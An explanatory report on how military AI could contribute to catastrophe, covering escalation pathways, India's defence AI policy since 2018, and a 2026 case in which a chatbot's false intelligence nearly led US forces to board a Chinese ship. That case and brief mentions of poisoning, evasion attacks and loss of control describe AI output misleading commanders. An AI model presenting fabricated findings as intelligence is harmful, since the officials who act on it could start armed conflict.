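# Catastrophic Risk from Military AI in National Defence Planning

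## What is military AI, and what would count as a catastrophe?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or defence ministries use for work ranging from intelligence analysis and planning to weapons and cyber operations. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023, Open Book Publishers) traces automation in weapons back to the sound-seeking torpedoes of the Second World War, and notes that the US military used an AI scheduling program to plan logistics in the first Gulf War. Militaries now use AI in many more parts of warfare, and experts from several fields have begun to study whether it could contribute to a global catastrophe.

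### Four uses of military AI

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends action to a human who decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage for objects of interest. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that by 2026 the system combined satellite images, sensor data and reports on troops, turned detected threats into proposed targets and offered commanders options for striking them.

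Maven's role in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 is only partly on the record. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, confirmed that AI tools did the first screening of incoming data, which left human analysts free for verification. He would not name the tools, but Manson's anonymous sources identified them as Maven and, inside it, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) relays a Washington Post account in which unnamed sources said that, during preparations for the war, Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

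The pace of the strikes is better documented. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds, though planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video message that "humans will always make final decisions", as TRT World reported in *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. Even if humans do make the final decisions, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can leave them formally in charge of decisions that nobody has really examined. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the time operators have to review each target is far too short to prevent mistakes.

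An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many of Ukraine's drones come close to this. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Smart weapons* that its forces already use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike Russian targets, and it wants every drone at the front to have such capabilities. In the sequence the ministry describes, the drone finds its position by comparing the ground below with stored maps, so it needs no satellite signal. A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled images, detects vehicles and people. A human operator chooses the target. The drone then locks on and flies the last stretch by itself, even if Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator.

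On that account, a person still selects the target, so the drone falls just short of the definition. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports that, according to the ministry, a neural network enables its mid-range drones to identify and engage targets deep in the Russian rear and to tell real equipment from decoys. If no operator confirms the target at that range, these drones meet the definition of autonomous weapons.

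The figure of 70 is the ministry's own count, and it covers anything with AI or computer vision, a much wider class than autonomous weapons. LB.ua (2026) reported it on 18 August in *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems*, but the ministry had given the same number on 18 April, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*. It is therefore probably a minimum and not a running total. The military reason for the effort is that units using autonomous navigation often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

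There is less public evidence about cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer networks and defence against them. The current example is the search for software vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Converging Risks* (2026) that a system that helps defenders find these flaws may also help attackers exploit them faster. In 2023 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that any state was systematically deploying AI-enabled cyber weapons. That finding may well be out of date, because states keep such programmes secret and AI systems have since become much better at writing code.

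A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A program trained to spot tanks can do only that, whereas a frontier model can summarise reports, write software and plan a task in several steps, though not equally well. In Maven, for example, Claude lets staff question the system in ordinary language. Military users had come to rely heavily on Claude by the time President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, hours before the bombing of Iran began. The armed forces went on using it in the campaign. A frontier model can also fall into more than one of the other categories, because the same model can sort intelligence for a staff officer and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network.

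### When is harm catastrophic?

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, great-power war or nuclear use. In an early definition that Maas and colleagues discuss, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković thought that 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe, but that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a span of minutes to several years.

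They admit that any such threshold is contestable, and theirs is awkward for defence planners because it excludes both atomic bombings of 1945, which killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. The broader definition therefore lists nuclear use and great-power war separately, since planners could not count on either staying small.

Most of the harm that people now associate with military AI is on a smaller scale than a catastrophe. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while TRT World puts the death toll at 175. According to TRT World, citing the New York Times, a preliminary US inquiry found that officers had used outdated intelligence. A partition had separated the school from the neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases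 still listed the site as a target. It remains unclear whether AI contributed. O'Connor refers to media reports of over-reliance on AI, while other observers suspect that humans alone made the false assumptions behind the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Minab was a grave event and may prove to have been unlawful, because the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets. It was not a catastrophe as defined above, since the threshold of one million deaths is roughly six thousand times its death toll. Legality and scale are separate questions, because most unlawful strikes do not start a much larger war and a lawful one could.

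Smaller errors are relevant to catastrophic risk because they show how a targeting process goes wrong. Targeting can fail without AI, as it did in 1988 when the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchecked false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up the error. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early US military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians. An old database entry and a hurried check led to the strike on a school in Minab, and the same two faults could do far more harm in a nuclear crisis.

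### Deterrence and how it fails

To follow how an error could grow to that size, one needs a few terms from nuclear strategy.

Deterrence is preventing an attack by convincing a rival that it would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. One state refrains from attacking another's cities, for example, because it expects to lose its own in return. Between nuclear powers, the threat of retaliation depends on second-strike capability, which means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines at sea, which an attacker would have to find before it could destroy them.

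Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first. Two states that keep all their missiles in known, unprotected places lack this stability, because whichever fires first can destroy the other's arsenal, and both governments know this.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows beyond what either side intended. For example, one side might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft. If the other side also relies on that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, it may mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear attack. The radar is part of that side's nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and give the order.

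In a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations make another feel less safe, so it arms too. A country that sends underwater drones to guard its own ports may frighten a neighbour whose submarines pass nearby into building more missiles. Rivals can ease the dilemma with confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce misreading between them, such as hotlines, data exchanges and advance notice of missile tests. The dilemma is most severe with a transformative weapon, one that people expect to change the military balance rather than just improve existing forces, as the atomic bomb did in 1945.

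### How military AI could lead to a catastrophe

Maas and colleagues ask whether military AI could be a global catastrophic risk in itself or would contribute to one through weapons that already exist.

To assess the first possibility, Maas and colleagues examine swarms, which are large groups of armed drones that coordinate with one another. They cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, who assumes that a small killer drone costs $100, that half of the drones succeed and that delivery doubles the cost. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then cost $40 million. A single US Minuteman III missile with its three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so.

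Their doubts rest more on supply and delivery. A 2019 industry estimate expected the world's armed forces to buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, and drones small enough to build by the million may lack the range or payload to kill at a distance. They also ask why a state with nuclear weapons would want a swarm for the same purpose. So they think autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to kill a million people in the near term, but they leave open some less-studied cases, such as drones that spread chemical or biological agents, or a government that turns a swarm on its own population. The supply figures are the weakest part of this argument because they predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where by the ministry's count more than 200 companies now make AI-enabled drones.

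Maas and colleagues see significantly more potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are already destructive enough to cause one. By one estimate, the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. AI could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe just by making their use more likely, and Maas and colleagues describe six ways it might.

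The most direct way AI could lead to nuclear war is if a state gives it part of the launch decision. Few states seem to want this, although the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system with a small human crew that could launch the arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. AI could also speed up a conflict until leaders have too little time to think, and they may rush simply because they believe a rival's AI is that fast. It could fail in a system connected to nuclear forces, such as a power grid or an intelligence database. People could use AI to forge reports that mislead those who advise on nuclear use, or to break into nuclear command networks. AI could also help one state track another's missile submarines, which would threaten the other state's second-strike capability and make a first strike more tempting.

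These scenarios can end in nuclear use in different ways. Intentional escalation is a deliberate choice, for instance by a government that believes it can destroy its rival's arsenal in one blow. In accidental escalation human and machine failures combine, and nobody makes a properly informed decision to launch. Catalytic escalation begins with an outsider: a third party tampers with one state's warning system, and two others go to war. (Maas and colleagues reserve "inadvertent" for mistaken use on the basis of wrong information, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

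All six scenarios are hypothetical, as Maas and colleagues acknowledge, and there has never been an all-out nuclear war from which to estimate the odds. They also expected military AI to be fairly mundane for some years, used mostly in areas such as logistics and maintenance. The wars in Iran and Ukraine have made that expectation out of date. This does not affect the nuclear argument, which depends on whether AI is used for warning, communication or hunting submarines. A state could use AI for all three while keeping it away from the front line.

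The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and thinks AI may raise all three at once. Its account also includes biological research and loss of control over AI systems. With these two additions, the dangers fall into five routes to catastrophe.

| Route | How it could end in catastrophe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken advice | Leaders act on a false warning or a bad recommendation and start or widen a war | Software classifies a missile test as an attack |
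| Weakened nuclear deterrence | A state believes that it can destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or the rival fears that it can | Naval drones track missile submarines |
| Loss or seizure of AI-run forces | Commanders lose control of armed machines, or an intruder takes control of them | Hackers redirect a drone fleet |
| Weapons of mass harm | AI helps someone to design, make or deliver weapons that kill on a mass scale | A swarm spreads a biological agent |
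| Racing | States field unsafe systems early because they fear falling behind | A ministry cuts testing short to match a rival |

The routes overlap. Racing in particular causes deaths only through the other four, because a ministry in a hurry is apt to put an untested system into a command post, a drone fleet or a nuclear warning centre.

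## What did India's defence task force promise about catastrophic risk?

In February 2018 India's Ministry of Defence set up a task force to plan the military use of AI. Three months later it announced eight goals for the group, one of which was "to mitigate catastrophic risk". The announcement does not define the phrase, and the goal does not reappear in the Ministry's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), the order that turned the group's work into policy.

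### The task force and its brief

The ministry's Department of Defence Production, which deals with arms manufacture, convened the task force. N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest industrial groups, led it. FORCE, an Indian defence magazine, quotes the department's view that AI may have a "transformative impact on national security" and is a dual-use technology that can bring economic growth as well as "military superiority".

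The task force had 18 members. They included the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the head of BEL, a state-owned electronics company, and representatives of the army, navy, air force, space agency, Atomic Energy Commission, universities and think tanks. The group therefore included people who understood nuclear matters, although an industrialist led it and the department responsible for arms production ran it.

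A separate civilian task force had already reported on AI. In March 2018 a member of the defence group, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), complained that the civilian report had dealt with national security in a "perfunctory manner". He presumed this was because the defence ministry had its own task force on the subject. If he was right, all the questions about AI and war had been left to the defence task force.

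On 21 May 2018 the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, opened a workshop for the task force in New Delhi, and the ministry issued a release. 5 Dariya News' *Nirmala Sitharaman Inaugurates Workshop on AI in National Security and Defence* (2018) reprints it at length, and a second reprint, *Minister sets goals for Task Force*, has the same wording for the goals. In slightly shortened form they were:

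- to establish a "tactical deterrent" in the region
- to support the peaceful and commercial use of AI
- to "mitigate catastrophic risk"
- to "visualize potential transformative weaponry" of the future
- to help keep non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in check
- to develop intelligent, autonomous robots
- to get better at collecting, analysing and creating data
- to strengthen cyber defence

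The release does not rank or explain these goals. "Tactical" usually describes battlefield weapons rather than long-range nuclear forces, so a tactical deterrent may mean forces whose AI would discourage an attack across a border. The region presumably includes Pakistan and China, India's two nuclear-armed neighbours. Both interpretations are guesses, and nearly every item on the list requires a similar guess.

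Under the terms of reference, the members had to study how leading countries such as the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Russia use AI, and how far India had got. They also had to recommend policies, funding, ways of working with start-ups (including American ones) and requests for information that the ministry should send to industry over the next two years.

One of the task force's terms of reference asked for recommendations on making India "a significant power of AI in defence" in aviation, naval systems, land systems, cyber, nuclear warfare and biological warfare. The recommendations had to cover "both defensive and offensive needs" and "counter AI", which presumably means ways of defeating an opponent's AI. The same term also asked for specific proposals on "arrangements for AI safety" within the defence sector.

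Read literally, this term invited ideas for offensive biological warfare. The ministry probably didn't want them, because India belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids developing or stockpiling such weapons. More probably, someone listed several areas and then attached one sentence about needs to the whole list. The nuclear entry is just as loose. It could cover anything from missile maintenance to early warning or target selection, and the danger differs enormously between them. Still, even if nobody had defined "catastrophe" for the task force, its brief included nuclear and biological weapons, which can cause one by any definition.

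The group's way of working may have mattered as much as the wording. At its second meeting, on 28 April, the members discussed software that learns from data what normal behaviour looks like in a given setting, then flags anything unusual for people to examine. They saw this as a key way to use AI. They decided to hold the May workshop to list "use cases", or particular jobs for which the forces might want such software. Officers of the army, navy, air force and coast guard took part in these discussions with representatives of nine state-owned defence companies and the Ordnance Factory Board.

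Use cases are a sensible way to plan robots or cyber defence, because a service can ask for a product and a company can build it. They are a poor way to find out whether a war might start by mistake, because no service is responsible for that problem and no company sells a solution. Sitharaman did raise limits at the workshop. Business Standard's *Use of AI in defence forces a key challenge* reports that she asked the task force to find out what would "encourage yet regulate" the use of AI in the forces. But regulation is a wider subject than catastrophe, and the workshop's title was about listing use cases.

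### From the goals to the implementing order

The task force gave Sitharaman its final report on 30 June 2018, less than five months after its first meeting. NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018) relays the ministry's statement, much of which restates the terms of reference as completed work. According to the statement, the group had studied the state of AI in India, recommended how India could become a significant power in the same six areas, including nuclear and biological warfare, and proposed policies and ways of working with private industry.

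May's goal of mitigating catastrophic risk is missing, and so is its request for safety arrangements, which had been in the same term of reference as the six areas of warfare. *Defence sector to use AI/ML*, a shorter account of the government's release, also omits them. Both accounts condense the original, so the ministry may have mentioned safety in a passage that neither outlet kept.

It is unclear whether the ministry ever published the full report, and these summaries show only which results officials thought worth announcing, not what the report leaves out. The members had instructions to make proposals on AI safety and may well have done so, perhaps in a part that the government keeps secret.

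A later official account also omits catastrophic risk. In March 2022 Ajay Bhatt, a junior defence minister, listed the task force's "major recommendations" in a written answer to the upper house of parliament. The recommendations, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, were to make AI part of defence strategy, create two new bodies, improve data management, expand data centres and test beds, work with industry, train personnel and set money aside. Test beds could serve safety if engineers use them to look for dangerous failures as well as to show that a product works. Nothing else on the list concerns safety. The word "major" suggests that there were other recommendations, which could include a safety proposal.

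The four-page implementing order of 8 February 2019 is the firmest evidence, because it assigned duties and money. The Ministry of Defence used it to create the Defence AI Council, which sits under the defence minister, and the Defence AI Project Agency, which carries out the programme. The council's members include the three service chiefs, the ministry's top civil servants, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO, the ministry's research arm), the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and people from industry and universities. The council must meet at least twice a year.

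The phrase "catastrophic risk" does not appear in the order. Most of the council's seven duties concern the spread of AI through the forces, covering strategy, data sharing, industry partnerships and technology purchases. One duty is to review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage of AI in defence", and another is to set policies that create a "deterrent for social and technology misuse".

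The duty to review safe use is the part of the order closest to the 2018 goal. It arguably covers that goal, since a safe military AI system presumably does not start a nuclear war. But the order has no test for what counts as safe and no list of uses that need special care. It does not require a review before a system enters service or give the council an explicit power to stop a system. The council's stated focus is "high quality and speedy adoption of AI-enabled systems at scale". With that focus and only two meetings a year, it could do serious work on extreme risks only if its chairman wanted it to.

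The project agency has ten duties, including choosing common technology, setting standards, finishing projects on time and within budget, and rewarding the use of AI in existing systems. None mentions safety, though technical standards could include it. The Secretary for Defence Production heads the agency and is also the council's member secretary. The same official therefore leads the effort to adopt AI and helps run the council, which reviews whether its use is safe.

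The order also reserves no seat for the Atomic Energy Commission on either body, and the National Security Adviser was sent a copy but not made a member. There may be an innocent explanation. India's nuclear weapons come under a separate Nuclear Command Authority, whose political council the prime minister chairs, and that authority could be considering AI in secret. If so, the division would make some sense, since the defence ministry would develop applications and the nuclear authorities would keep them away from the arsenal. But many of the dangerous cases involve both. A false report from one of the ministry's conventional surveillance systems, for example, could reach a national leader in a crisis and affect a decision about nuclear weapons.

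Funding reflected the same priorities. The task force had proposed a fund of 1,000 crore (10 billion) rupees a year for five years. Under the order, each of the three service headquarters must set aside 100 crore a year for AI applications, and the project agency gets another 100 crore. The total is 400 crore a year, two-fifths of the proposed amount. The agency's share is for carrying out the recommendations, such as projects, infrastructure, data and training. Some of that could pay for safety testing, but no money is set aside specifically for it.

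### What could "catastrophic risk" have meant?

The phrase has several possible meanings, and they would have led the ministry to do quite different things.

The goal on catastrophic risk may refer to the AI of India's rivals. The terms of reference give this reading some support, because they ask for a study of other countries' military AI and for "counter AI" measures. But on this reading, India would reduce the risk by having better AI than its opponents, which makes the goal hard to distinguish from the tactical deterrent on the same list. A drafter who meant that had little reason to add a separate item. The study of foreign AI also looks more like an effort to learn from the leaders than to assess threats, since the five countries named include Japan and Germany but not Pakistan.

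A second candidate is India's own AI, which could fail, mislead a commander or escape control. The best evidence for this is the request for safety arrangements "within defence ecosystem", a phrase that suggests Indian systems. The terms also include a request for policies to "regulate and encourage" AI in the defence sector, and Sitharaman asked much the same question at the workshop. But "AI safety" can mean anything from keeping a drone from falling on its operator to preventing the end of civilisation, and the brief does not indicate what the ministry meant by it.

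The catastrophic-risk goal may also refer to terrorists and other non-state actors, particularly as biological warfare is among the areas of study. Someone without an army could use AI to help make a pathogen, or could break into a state's networks. But the task force had a separate goal of keeping non-state actors in check, so the catastrophic-risk goal would be redundant if it meant the same thing.

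"To mitigate catastrophic risk" could also mean using AI against disasters of any origin, such as an epidemic, a reactor accident or a surprise attack. Several of the other goals on the list treat AI as a tool against dangers that come from elsewhere. For instance, the ministry wanted AI to strengthen cyber defence and to help against non-state actors. The members' interest in software that flags unusual behaviour would fit this reading, but neither the terms of reference nor the later summaries mention a project to use AI against such disasters.

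The second reading has the most support in the terms of reference, but not by a wide margin. The drafters may also have had no particular danger in mind and included the phrase because it sounded like something a responsible plan should contain. Each danger calls for a different response. Rivals' AI calls for intelligence work and better defences, India's own AI for testing and rules about where the forces may not use it, and terrorism for controls on laboratories and on access to AI models. The ministry did not publicly choose among them, so no official had a specific task to be judged on.

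Some of the gravest dangers fit none of these readings well because they come from how two states react to each other. India's AI and Pakistan's could each work exactly as intended, and the two governments could still have too little time to think.

### What the ministry built after 2019

The programme of applications went ahead, and by March 2022 the state-owned defence companies had completed 26 of 61 planned AI projects, according to Bhatt's reply. India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* reports that the total had risen to 40 of 70 in another reply, apparently from later the same year. A project may be a translation tool or part of a weapon, and neither reply gives the number that passed or failed a safety test.

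The armed forces had meanwhile set up a subcommittee and a joint working group on AI, written data policies and begun sending officers on courses. The army opened an AI centre in January 2022 at its college of telecommunication engineering in Madhya Pradesh. According to OpenGov Asia, the centre has overseen more than 140 deployments of emerging technology. The army's theme for 2025 was "Year of Technology Absorption".

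In July 2022 Sitharaman's successor, Rajnath Singh, presented 75 AI products for defence. In his speech, published on his website, he said that new autonomous weapons "can destroy enemy establishments without human control". He was describing a change in warfare, which he presented as welcome, and was not setting policy on when Indian weapons may fire without a person's approval. But his wording suggests that catastrophe was not his main concern.

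The first substantial document on safety came in October 2024, when General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of DRDO, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework and Guidelines for the Armed Forces. DRDO (2024) presented it as a way to bring trustworthy AI into "critical defence operations". According to ANI's *AI revolutionising modern warfare* (2024), Chauhan said that recent wars had shown how AI was changing combat, and stressed that the forces' systems had to withstand an adversary's attacks.

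*Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) lists the framework's five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Evaluators can apply them throughout a system's development. This is a real advance on the 2019 order, which used the word "safe" without elaborating on it. The principles are also relevant to catastrophic risk, at least where the risk comes from mistaken advice. Evaluators who test a warning system for robustness might discover that it mistakes a missile test for an attack when the weather is bad or when someone has tampered with its data.

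Principles of this kind are limited because they apply to one system at a time. They help an evaluator decide whether a drone's software can recognise a tank, but not whether a large fleet of such drones would lead a neighbour to put its missiles on alert. A highly reliable fleet might be more alarming than an unreliable one. The five principles don't address this, though the guidelines may do so elsewhere.

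Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, also argues that India's governance of defence AI "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". She says it depends on each organisation's internal practices, with no law or penalties to enforce them. She adds that the defence and intelligence organisations build their AI separately. That would make it harder for any single office to know where AI has been used in the steps leading to a major decision.

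Her own proposals show how differently people can understand safety. She recommends that the forces introduce AI in stages. At first, people check all of the system's work and correct it. Later, they supervise and step in only when necessary. Eventually, if there is enough confidence in the system, it may run with minimal human intervention. She considers this gradual approach responsible, and it probably is for routine work such as sorting data or predicting when an aircraft part will fail. The argument is much weaker for decisions that could start a war, because confidence has to come from experience, and no military has experience of running AI during a nuclear crisis.

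Evidence given to parliament made the ministry's thinking about risk more visible. In June 2025 officials of the ministry and DRDO appeared before the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, whose report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), reached both houses on 30 March 2026. Its defence section lists "Lethal Autonomous weapon systems" among newer fields of research, next to cyber security, logistics and simulators. ThePrint attributes this research to DRDO, but the passage in the report credits state-owned companies, universities, start-ups and unspecified organisations. The entry does not show how far the research has got or that India has such weapons in service. It does show that the task force's goal of developing autonomous systems had become a programme that included lethal weapons.

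The same section lists the challenges AI poses for the defence sector. Much of the list deals with scarce data, inadequate computing and old tanks and aircraft that are hard to connect to modern software. Its ethical and legal concerns include opaque decisions and over-reliance, which it describes, much like automation bias, as reduced human judgement and accountability. It also covers attacks in which an enemy crafts an input that fools an AI system (evasion), corrupts the data the system learns from (poisoning) or extracts information from it.

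In response, the officials offered three sensible measures: the ETAI framework, human oversight "in critical operations", and logging and monitoring once a system is in use. Oversight is the most relevant to catastrophe but also the vaguest, because the section does not define a critical operation or specify how much time and information the overseer should have. Seven years after the 2018 goal was set, the officials did not list escalation between states as a challenge, though it was the danger that best fitted that goal.

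When the committee asked what policies and investments India needed, the ministry called for better datasets, Indian language models for strategic use and less dependence on imported AI chips. Vision IAS's *Standing Committee Report on Impact of the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary for civil service exam candidates, includes guardrails for AI in defence among the committee's recommendations. Such a recommendation carries political weight but does not bind the ministry.

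India's civilian AI policy is unlikely to make up for what defence policy lacks. PIB (2026), the government's press bureau, describes general guidelines that favour "innovation over restraint" and recommend an AI Safety Institute. It is uncertain whether these guidelines apply to the armed forces. According to the committee's report, the civilian IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees over five years, of which about 20 crore, or 0.2 per cent, is for safe and trusted AI, although a safety project needs far less money than a data centre.

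By 2026 Singh's tone had changed. At a security conference on 30 April he said that "when we talk about deterrence, we can't just see a rosy picture of AI", according to Lokmat Times' *AI like Bhasmasur, can't just see rosy picture*. He named deepfakes, cyber warfare and autonomous weapons as new challenges, and compared AI to Bhasmasur, a demon in Hindu mythology. The god Shiva gives Bhasmasur the power to burn anyone to ashes by touching their head. The demon tries to use it on Shiva himself, but another god tricks him into touching his own head.

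Singh used the Bhasmasur story to warn that AI could do harm in many sectors if it fell into the wrong hands, which is closest to the non-state reading of the 2018 goal. He did not use it for the broader warning it would suit, about a state whose own weapons turn against it. Republic World's *AI Like Bhasmasur, Can't Just See Rosy Picture* reports that he also cited the successful use of AI in Operation Sindoor, India's military campaign against Pakistan in May 2025.

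## Could mistaken advice from an AI system start a war?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had produced false intelligence that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The case is probably the clearest public example of how mistaken AI advice could bring two nuclear powers into conflict, though nearly all the details come from unnamed sources.

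### The Chinese ship

US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

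Commanders believed the report and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to four sources cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The article also cites two sources who said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials re-examined the report, found that AI had helped to produce it and realised that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and the ship continued its voyage.

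CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is not publicly known which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced a mistake.

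Accounts also differ on who combined the evidence. Most attribute this to the chatbot, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes an analyst who gave it a mixture of classified and public material. The difference matters for prevention because an analyst who had assembled the material could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. If the chatbot searched government databases by itself, it may have used documents that the analyst never read.

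The biggest unknown is what prompted the late check. If a rule requires officials to trace a report back to its sources before an armed boarding, a safeguard worked, though only at the last moment, but if someone just happened to have doubts, the United States was lucky.

Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's questions, and the many news stories that followed repeat CNN's account without adding sources. Congress has not confirmed it either. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, relying on public reports, wrote to ask the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. In October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the incident when they asked the White House for a briefing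 on the president's own use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They wrote that the incident could easily have led to a war with China, which was their judgement rather than new evidence.

The senators' letter mentioned the ship alongside the strike on the school in Minab, where the evidence against AI is weaker. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures in that strike, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. If CNN's sources are right, AI played a much more direct role in the ship case, because the false claim came from a chatbot.

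### How a wrong answer becomes an operation

A chatbot's mistake does little harm while it stays on an analyst's screen. Chatbots run on language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, and the result can be fluent but false. Engineers call such errors "hallucinations". This hallucination also fitted what people expected, because the United States was at war over Iran's nuclear ambitions and anyone watching shipping in the region was presumably alert for this kind of cargo.

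The second use of AI, to format the report, may have done more damage than the first. As far as anyone knows, the formatting added no new error, but it hid signs of the original one. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report format as reliable. Anyone who read the original exchange could have seen the question, the answer and perhaps the lack of evidence connecting them, but the finished report looked like a colleague's considered judgement.

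Automation bias can explain why the analyst passed the answer on, but it explains the commanders' behaviour much less well, because they apparently did not know that AI was involved. They trusted the format and the organisation behind it, which is usually sensible. Teaching commanders to be sceptical of AI would therefore not have helped much in this case, but a label on the report disclosing the use of AI might have.

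There was also time pressure, because a ship keeps moving and a commander who waits for certainty may lose the chance to stop it. AI can add to this pressure before a report reaches the commander. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that some officials told CNN the technology was pushing analysts to produce intelligence faster.

If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship but not the chatbot's answer, and it would probably have assumed that Washington had made a deliberate decision. It might have sent warships to escort other vessels, or detained an American ship in return. US officers who still believed the report could have taken a strong reaction as proof that the cargo was important. By then both governments would have been responding to real events, and correcting the original mistake might not have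 been enough to end the crisis.

There is good reason to doubt that the 2026 incident would have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and Washington refused to apologise, but there was no war. This is only partly reassuring, because China agreed to the search of the *Yinhe* in peacetime, whereas in 2026 the Americans were preparing an armed boarding during a war. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

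### Why volume and speed matter

If people make the same mistakes as AI, then AI adds to the danger mainly by changing how many reports are written and how carefully anyone reads them. Suppose analysts write 10,000 reports, 1 per cent of them are seriously wrong, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the bad ones. Of the 100 bad reports, five get through.

The general rule is:

errors that get through = number of reports × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

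AI can affect all three terms.

| Case | Reports | Seriously wrong | Caught in review | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% (100) | 95% | 5 |
| Ten times the volume | 100,000 | 1% (1,000) | 95% | 50 |
| Ten times the volume, hurried review | 100,000 | 1% (1,000) | 80% | 200 |
| The same, with a more accurate AI | 100,000 | 0.2% (200) | 80% | 40 |
| Original volume, accurate AI, complacent review | 10,000 | 0.2% (20) | 50% | 10 |

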